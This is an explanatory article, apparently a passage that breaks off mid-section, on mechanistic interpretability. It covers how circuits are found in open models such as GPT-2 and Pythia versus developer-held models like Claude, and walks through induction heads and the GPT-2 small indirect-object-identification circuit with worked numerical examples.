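# Circuits found in open models and circuits found inside Claude: what each kind of access made possible

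## What is a circuit, and what access does it take to find one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. Much of this work on language models involves searching for circuits. A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

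Some of the best-known circuits come from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Others come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights only its developer, Anthropic, holds. The Claude results cover more striking behaviour, including planning and multi-step reasoning. Privileged access may partly explain this difference, but the two sets of studies also used models of different sizes and quite different methods.

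### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and they predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. For example, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model completes with "Rome".

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds something to it:

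stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way layers pass information to one another. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can ask how much each part of the model contributed to it.

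At the last position, over the word "in", the stream initially holds no information about any landmark. Attention heads supply it by moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head separately determines which tokens to take information from and what information to copy. MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers, process each position separately. An MLP layer consists of many neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream and writes to the stream in proportion to that number. In simplified terms, neurons at the "Colosseum" position add information about Rome, a head carries it to the end of the sentence, and later layers use it to make the model more likely to output "Rome".

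Finally, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If "Rome" scores 3 higher than "Paris", it is about 20 times as likely (e³ ≈ 20).

### Whole components or learned features

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small picks the right one of two names to end a sentence. It treats the model as a graph, whose nodes are terms in the computation and whose edges are the interactions between them, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. This definition leaves open what should count as a node, and researchers have taken two approaches.

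One option is to use the parts the architecture supplies, which are heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and a small team can test them one by one. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review from many laboratories, points out that a single head can do several unrelated jobs and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. Early researchers had particular trouble with MLP layers. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads and left the MLPs for later work, and Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLP layers.

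Single neurons are a finer unit of study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. In the paper, a feature is a recognisable property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations (the values it computes on a given prompt). A space with many dimensions has room for far more *almost* perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. This is called superposition.

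A one-dimensional example shows why sharing a dimension can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Suppose one number has to carry two features, A and B, with A pushing it up and B pushing it down. If A is active at 0.8 and B is off, the number is 0.8, which is the correct value for A. Flipping the sign to read B gives −0.8, which the network's cut-off at zero turns into 0, the correct value for B. If both features are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both, so the arrangement works when the two are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues found such opposed pairs in the small networks they trained, once the features were rare enough. When every feature was always active, the same networks kept the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest.

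If superposition is common in real models, directions make better nodes, but someone first has to find them, usually by training a second network. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Transcoders and attribution graphs build on the same idea. Transcoders imitate an MLP layer using a few active features, and attribution graphs map how such features influence one another on a single prompt. The extra network costs money to train, and its imitation always misses some of the original computation.

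Recent work has weakened the case against using neurons as the units of a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce subject-verb agreement almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. That is roughly as compact as a circuit built from learned features. They attribute the earlier pessimism partly to measuring the output of the MLP layer, after it mixes its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with learned features.

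In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of the learned features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The neurons were about as readable as learned features at their strongest activations, but their meanings were mixed across the full range of activations. Polysemantic neurons do exist, but calling neurons unreadable is too strong.

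### Testing a part by replacing it

An attention head can be active on a prompt without affecting the answer, so researchers test whether it belongs to a circuit by intervening on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches off a component to see how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because later layers may depend on that average and because zero ablation gave them noisy results.

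Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an internal value with the value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Both are English prompts about a landmark's location, so only the landmark differs. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output with its saved value. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter.

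Suppose the logit difference ("Rome" minus "Paris") is 3 on the Colosseum prompt and −3 on the Louvre prompt.

| Run on the Colosseum prompt | Logit difference | Odds, Rome to Paris |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.0 | 20 to 1 |
| Head A's output from the Louvre run | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Head B's output from the Louvre run | 2.9 | 18 to 1 |

Replacing head A closes 2.5 of the 6 points that separate the two prompts, so head A probably belongs to the circuit that tells the landmarks apart. Head B hardly matters for that, but it could still matter for something the prompts share, such as grammar, because patching detects only the parts that handle the difference between them.

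Researchers like the logit difference because contributions to it roughly add up, as they do in the residual stream. Probabilities are harder to work with because, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

The direction of the patch matters too. Putting Louvre values into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer "Rome", while putting Colosseum values into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The results can disagree, as a toy circuit from the same authors shows. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Restoring the neuron's output alone repairs it, but restoring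 the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Redundancy causes a different problem. If either of two heads can do the job, knocking them out one at a time leaves the score at 3, so both look unnecessary.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found an example of this in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons, in six different layers, promote words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them barely affected the model's predictions, but removing all six changed them drastically, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of 4.99. The researchers then kept the six, plus four neurons that are active on nearly everything, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. Cases this tidy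 are a minority. The groups of neurons they found could account for the contribution of even a single layer on only 10.3% of new prompts.

To grade a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Arora and colleagues express this as a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 3, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit alone 2.7, faithfulness is 0.9.

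### Four kinds of access

All of these tests read or overwrite numbers inside the model, which someone who can only send it prompts cannot do.

Queries alone can still be useful. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues credit purely behavioural experiments with the discovery of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. But they doubt that such experiments can settle whether a model plans ahead or only produces text that looks planned. The Colosseum prompt has the same problem. Queries can show that changing the landmark changes the city, but not whether the computation went straight from "Colosseum" to "Rome" or passed through "Italy", since both routes end in the same word. Some services also return token probabilities, which would let a researcher measure the 3 in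 the table above but not run the experiment that produces the 0.5.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists mechanistic interpretability among the techniques that need weights and activations. Outsiders rarely get these for commercial models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often limit even invited safety evaluators to querying the model. Two such evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

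A researcher who downloads a model's weights can save or overwrite any activation, compute gradients, train transcoders, and publish code that lets others repeat the whole experiment. The researcher is still limited by hardware and by anything the developer chose not to release, such as the training data.

A third option is to train a model oneself. Elhage and colleagues used transformers of at most two layers because they could work through the mathematics in full, and they found induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Academics can train small models as well as companies can. Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, describe a university-led group that trained a model of 1.2 million parameters, with six layers of one head each, to find paths through tree diagrams. It solved 99.7% of unseen examples. Whoever trains a model controls its architecture and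 training data, which isn't possible with a downloaded model. But findings about a tree-tracing network may not carry over to a model trained on ordinary text.

A developer can perform the same operations on its own production model as researchers can on a downloaded one, and customers use that production model. The developer also has the training data, the engineers who built the model and, usually, far more computing power than a university. But nobody else can repeat the experiment on that model, so readers depend on what the developer publishes.

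This last restriction is more a matter of policy than of technology. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, under which outsiders can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. That would be enough for every test above, because circuit work requires only the ability to compute with the weights and change activations. Researchers usually get that ability by having a copy of the weights. Developers have reasons for caution, though. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct a model, and that even token probabilities can reveal details of its architecture.

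### Three separate distinctions

A model's size and whether it is open don't determine which method researchers can use to find circuits in it. Researchers at DeepMind, whose work Yao and Prakash summarise, applied head-level methods to Chinchilla, an in-house research model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. They picked out 45 heads that explained 80% of the scores it gave to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Lindsey and colleagues report attribution graphs, which are built from learned features, for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, all small, downloadable models.

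| Model | Access | Size | Parts of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models (Elhage and colleagues) | Developer's own research models | Two layers at most | Heads |
| GPT-2 small (Wang and colleagues) | Open weights | 12 layers | Heads |
| Chinchilla (Yao and Prakash) | Developer's own research model | 70 billion parameters | Heads |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Shilov and colleagues) | Open weights | 8 billion parameters | Neurons |
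| Gemma-2-2B (Lindsey and colleagues) | Open weights | 2 billion parameters | Learned features |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Developer's production model | Undisclosed | Learned features |

The GPT-2 name circuit and a Claude attribution graph differ in access, model size, method, date and budget, so further evidence is needed to show that access explains any difference between the two findings. Comparisons are more informative when they hold something fixed, for example by using the same feature method on Claude and on an open model, or both methods on one behaviour in GPT-2. Even these can't isolate access completely, because no downloadable model is otherwise identical to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Access affects who can look for circuits and whether anyone else can check the result, but it doesn't change the circuits themselves.

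## Were induction heads found in an open model?

Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, were not first found in an open model. Chris Olah of Anthropic discovered them, and Elhage and colleagues described them in December 2021 using small attention-only models (without MLP layers) that Nelson Elhage had trained in-house. They are among the most cited findings in this field, and people sometimes credit them to the early work on GPT-2. Outsiders found similar heads in GPT-2 within a few months of the 2021 description, and much of the later testing used open models.

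### How two heads continue a pattern

Given the text "Mrs Dursley smiled because Mrs", with each word treated as one token, an induction circuit uses two heads in different layers to make "Dursley" more likely to come next.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information forward. The residual stream over "Dursley" now holds two facts: this token is "Dursley", and the token before it was "Mrs".
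2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Mrs" attends to the position whose previous token was also "Mrs". That is the position of "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

This procedure doesn't depend on which two tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues checked this by repeating sequences of random tokens three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help with such text, but the heads still attended to the right positions.

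Separate sets of weights find the match and copy the result. Write x_i for the stream at position i. A head multiplies it by a query matrix W_Q, multiplies the stream at each position it can attend to by a key matrix W_K, and compares the two:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Two more matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head writes:

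output at i = sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues call the first part the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit. Suppose the score for "Dursley" is 5 and the score for each of the other four positions is 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, "Dursley" gets 148/152 of the attention, or 97%. If the OV part would add 4 to the logit of "Dursley" at full attention, it adds about 3.9 here, which makes "Dursley" roughly 50 times as likely relative to a token the head leaves alone. (Attribution graphs, which hold attention weights fixed, leave the QK half of this unexplained.)

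An induction head can't form in a one-layer model because the residual stream over "Dursley" contains only "Dursley" when the head computes its key, so the attention score cannot depend on the word before. In a two-layer model, the first layer can add information about the previous word to the stream before the second layer computes its keys. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition.

One-layer models copy more crudely. In the one the team examined, about 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of the token they attended to, in places where the training data made that token a plausible continuation. Because the QK and OV parts work separately, such a head makes predictable mistakes. If it promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay".

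The team also checked the two-layer account against the model's weights. Matching a token with itself and copying it both require a matrix that maps tokens to themselves, and positive eigenvalues are a sign of this. All the induction heads scored near the top on this measure for both matching and copying, which the researchers treated as strong evidence but not proof. They later corrected one diagram after finding a bug in their software. The corrected version showed a somewhat more complicated circuit, in which two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

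Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organisation, found the same pair of heads in two-layer attention-only models, which are among the simplest transformers studied. It also measured how completely the description accounted for what the heads did. Replacing the first head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating that head. A simple matching rule for the induction head recovered only about 65%. Letting the rule match on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%, which left about a quarter of what the head did unexplained.

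### A much larger claim

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, from one layer up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

Reading a circuit from the weights was too hard in models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a random sequence that repeats, an induction head must do two things:

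- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.
- **Copying:** it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

They also needed a measure of in-context learning. The usual sense, learning a task from examples, also goes by the name few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues used a broader notion, that later tokens should be easier to predict because more text precedes them:

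in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a more negative score means context helps more. A gap of 0.4 means the geometric average of that probability is about 1.5 times as high late in the text as early on.

This gap was below 0.15 early in training, rose suddenly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the otherwise smooth training loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

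The coincidence in timing was the first of six arguments. For the second, the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. When s is near 0, the key over "Dursley" is effectively the key for "Mrs", so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

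The third and strongest argument came from ablation. When the researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. Oddly, removing most other heads improved the in-context learning score. They attributed this to the model having more to gain from context when its ordinary prediction is damaged, which can raise the score because it measures a difference rather than skill itself.

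The fourth argument used examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that met the copying definition also helped translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Induction heads may therefore match similar meanings as well as identical tokens. The fifth argument was that the known mechanism could do this if the streams it compared held more abstract information. The sixth was that the measurements looked alike from small models to large ones.

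Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, taking the strongest argument for each case:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim in the bottom-right cell drew most of the attention and has the weakest support. The researchers themselves suggested that the bump might instead mark the point where a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then appear alongside other mechanisms that need the same ability, and in a large model those mechanisms could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

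### What training the models in-house allowed

GPT-2's released weights come from the finished model, so they would have shown that induction heads exist but not when they formed. Anthropic saved 200 snapshots of each small model, one every 50 training steps. The blended-key experiment required training new models from scratch, as did a check that the bump also appears in models trained only on books.

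Anthropic had complete access to the 13-billion-parameter model, but ablating all of its heads would have taken too much compute. The team estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head in a model grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so going from 13 million parameters to 13 billion would multiply it by about 10,000. The large models therefore had no ablations, and the last column of the table contains no causal evidence. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, so the timing evidence for them is much coarser.

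The experiments that produced causal evidence used models with one to six layers, trained on about 10 billion tokens. A well-equipped university could train such models, so the original discovery depended more on deciding to train them than on having access to a commercial model.

### Induction heads in GPT-2 and Pythia

Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, so anyone with a model's weights can test for them. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, did so for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar open model, in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He found likely induction heads from about the middle layers onward. In the largest GPT-2, head 20 of layer 21 attended to the right place for nearly every token of a repeated paragraph. Induction heads also appear in the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names.

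An induction head in GPT-2 can pass the same behavioural test as one in Anthropic's small models but belong to a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they called pointer arithmetic. In "Mrs Dursley smiled because Mrs", an earlier head at the final "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position, number 1. The induction head then shifts that number by one and attends to position 2. This works because GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream. Anthropic's models didn't, so they couldn't use this mechanism.

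Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, gave outsiders snapshots from throughout training, which GPT-2 had not. Its models have induction heads too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong prefix matching in all eight small open models it tested, with top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the best induction head damaged copying, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth damaged it as much or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the drops were 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP. Attention heads alone therefore don't fully explain copying in ordinary models.

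Researchers can now also better predict when the bump occurs. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that batch size and context length together predict when induction heads form, regardless of the model's size. They also found that whether the heads form at all depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training data.

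### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

Consider the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The answer, "Cairo", is nowhere in the text, so literal copying can't supply it.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another mechanism, found in the open model GPT-J. Certain heads carry a compact representation of the task. Averaging their outputs over many prompts about, say, antonyms gives a vector, and adding that vector to a prompt with no examples can make the model produce antonyms. Some of these heads were induction heads, while others attended to the example answers in the same way but failed the test on repeated random tokens.

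Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output from unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

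The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score barely overlapped, and in seven of the 12 models they had no heads in common. But heads near the top on one score tended to rank high on the other, so removing induction heads can also remove some function vector heads by accident. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, removing heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. Removing function vector heads still badly hurt few-shot accuracy, but in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random.

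These results differ from the 2022 results mostly because the two teams measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. On few-shot tasks, function vector heads mattered more. Model size also explains part of the difference, since the two kinds of head contributed about equally to few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model.

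The 2022 paper contained a hint of this. Its in-context learning score was nearly the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, which the researchers called strange. The two models were unlikely to be equally good at learning tasks from examples, so the score probably missed much of what people mean by in-context learning.

Induction heads might still be necessary as a stage in training. In the Pythia snapshots, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had begun as induction heads, but none of the induction heads had begun as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

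Testing that idea required changing how a model was trained. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on Pythia's published recipe. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the loss at every position where copying the continuation of an earlier pair would give the right token, about 32% of the data. This removed most of the training signal for learning induction.

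| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that exceeded 80% prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy, 34 tasks that need more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Copying remained intact, at 93.5%, when the same number of positions were ignored at random, so the loss of data wasn't responsible. The sudden transition disappeared, but the ability to do the 34 tasks emerged at about the same point in training, and function vector heads still formed and mattered. The last row suggests that the ordinary model got part of its score by repeating answers it had seen in the examples.

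The result is limited because accuracy was low for both models, the main comparison rests on one training run of each, and weak prefix matching survived. Two further runs and a pair of larger models, at 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends. I read the result as good evidence against a strict dependence on the sudden transition, but weaker evidence that induction gives no help.

 

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) later found the same split between the two kinds of head in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models in three ways: normally, by starting with a shallow model and duplicating its layers, and by running one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse held for the loss-based score. But on both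 measures, the other two kinds of model relied more on induction heads than the normally trained ones did. How much induction heads matter therefore depends on how a model gets its depth, as well as on its size.

Function vectors are also an incomplete explanation. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models work against the correct answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests whether function vectors carry out a more abstract kind of induction, which matches items by their roles rather than their identities. In the open model Gemma 2-2B, adding a function vector raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86% on ABA patterns and from 11% to 89% on ABB patterns. Removing the heads thought to perform abstract induction cut the 86% to 65% but left the 89% unchanged, so function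 vectors could fully replace those heads on ABB but only partly on ABA.

The 2022 hypothesis has held up best where its evidence was causal. Induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in small attention-only models, and they remain important in larger models for copying and for predicting later tokens. But the hypothesis now looks wrong as an account of how larger models learn tasks from a few examples, at least in open models of up to 7 billion parameters. Researchers have run ablations on those models that were too expensive for Anthropic to run on its own large models.

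## How does GPT-2 small pick the right name?

GPT-2 small usually continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In November 2022, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it does so using 26 attention heads, which detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the other one. They believed their work was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from beginning to end.

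Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The researchers built their sentences from 15 templates, filling the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Either name could come first in the opening clause. Every word they inserted was a single token, which kept positions aligned across sentences.

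They scored the model by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The wrong name scored higher in only 0.7% of sentences. But the average probability of the right name was 0.49, because the model also assigns probability to words that aren't names. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that retraces the analysis, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" 70%, "the" 4.7%, "John" 4.5% and "them" 4.1% after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The logit difference leaves out "the" and "them", so the circuit explains why "Mary" scores higher than "John" but not why the model predicts a name at all.

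### Seven classes of head

The behaviour amounts to a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. The hard part for a transformer is noticing the repetition. According to the notebook, a head at the final "to" can't easily count names, because putting 0.3 of its attention on each of two Johns has the same result as putting 0.6 on a single John. The repetition is easier to detect at the second "John", where a head only has to look for an earlier copy of the current token.

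GPT-2 small works in that order. It detects the repetition at the second "John", then moves the result to the final "to", where it makes its prediction. Researchers label a head by its layer and number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and", after the first "John" | Record that the token before was "John" |
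| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | Attend to the "and" after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Bring over information about the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
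| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The duplicate-token heads and induction heads find the repetition in parallel, and both feed the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. Only the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads to mark the "and".

The S-inhibition heads leave "John" in the residual stream but change the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. If a name mover would otherwise give "Mary" and the first "John" equal attention scores, lowering the score for "John" by 3 gives "Mary" about 20 times as much attention as "John", so the name mover copies mostly "Mary".

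### Path patching

Activation patching can show that head 8.6 matters, but not how it affects the answer. Every later layer can read what 8.6 adds to the residual stream. If patching 8.6 changes the answer, the head might have affected the logits directly, or it might have changed where a head in layer 9 attends.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. It measures how much one head, the sender, affects the answer through one chosen part of the model, the receiver. It also needs a second sentence in which nobody's name repeats, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". To test whether 8.6 affects the answer through the query of name mover 9.9, a researcher would do the following:

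1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give 8.6 its output from the Kate sentence and hold every other head at its original output. Let the MLP layers compute as usual. Record the query that 9.9 would now form.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the query of 9.9 to the recorded one. Let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

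Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the recorded query contains only changes that reached head 9.9 without passing through another head. The changes may still have passed through MLP layers, so "direct" means direct between heads. The researchers averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output. It used path patching, with the final residual stream as the receiver, to find the heads that directly affect the logits. The heads that raised the logit of the right name, "Mary", were the name movers. They attend to "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more strongly they write it. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also had a large effect, but they lowered the right name's logit.

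Next, to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", the team made the name movers' queries the receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the clearest effect. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the team called these heads S-inhibition heads.

From the final "to", these four heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". To find out what information they get there, the researchers patched their values, the part of a head's input that determines what it copies. This identified duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which the team called "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less distinct.

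The last receiver was the keys of the induction heads at the "and" after the first "John", and path patching there identified previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. Path patching showed no significant effect through the induction heads' queries, so on this task these heads don't seem to use the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2.

To check whether the early heads' roles in the table depended on the IOI templates, the team also tested them on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest in the model for attending to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to duplicates. Head 0.10 failed this test. In ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier copy.

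### A position as well as a name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself or the position of its first occurrence. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences.

For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name as the original but swaps the order of the first two names. S-inhibition outputs from this sentence carry the correct name and the wrong position. Replacing both names with random ones instead preserves the position but makes the name irrelevant.

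The team found that a simple sum roughly predicts the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Name works the same way, but is 0 if the name signal comes from an unrelated name.

| Position signal | Name signal | Measured | Predicted by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3.55 | 3.30 |
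| Correct | Unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Correct | Reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Reversed | Correct | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Reversed | Unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Position matters more than twice as much as the name does. In the fourth row, the S-inhibition heads still supply "John" as the name to avoid but give the position of "Mary", and the model chooses "John".

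The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the team altered only the position information in these heads' outputs, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. It fell less than 8% as much when they changed the repeated name but kept its position. The signal probably encodes the distance between the two Johns rather than an absolute position, since lengthening the start of the sentence had almost no effect (3.56 before and 3.57 after).

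An induction head normally raises the logit of the token it attends to, which here would be "and", but in the IOI circuit later heads use its output to locate the first "John". The TransformerLens notebook suggests that GPT-2 first developed induction heads for their usual purpose and later in training came to use them for this one too. If so, circuits in larger models may be harder to work out, because more of their parts will serve several purposes.

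### Backup heads and negative heads

The three name movers do nearly the same thing, so the researchers wondered whether they had missed others. When they knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail.

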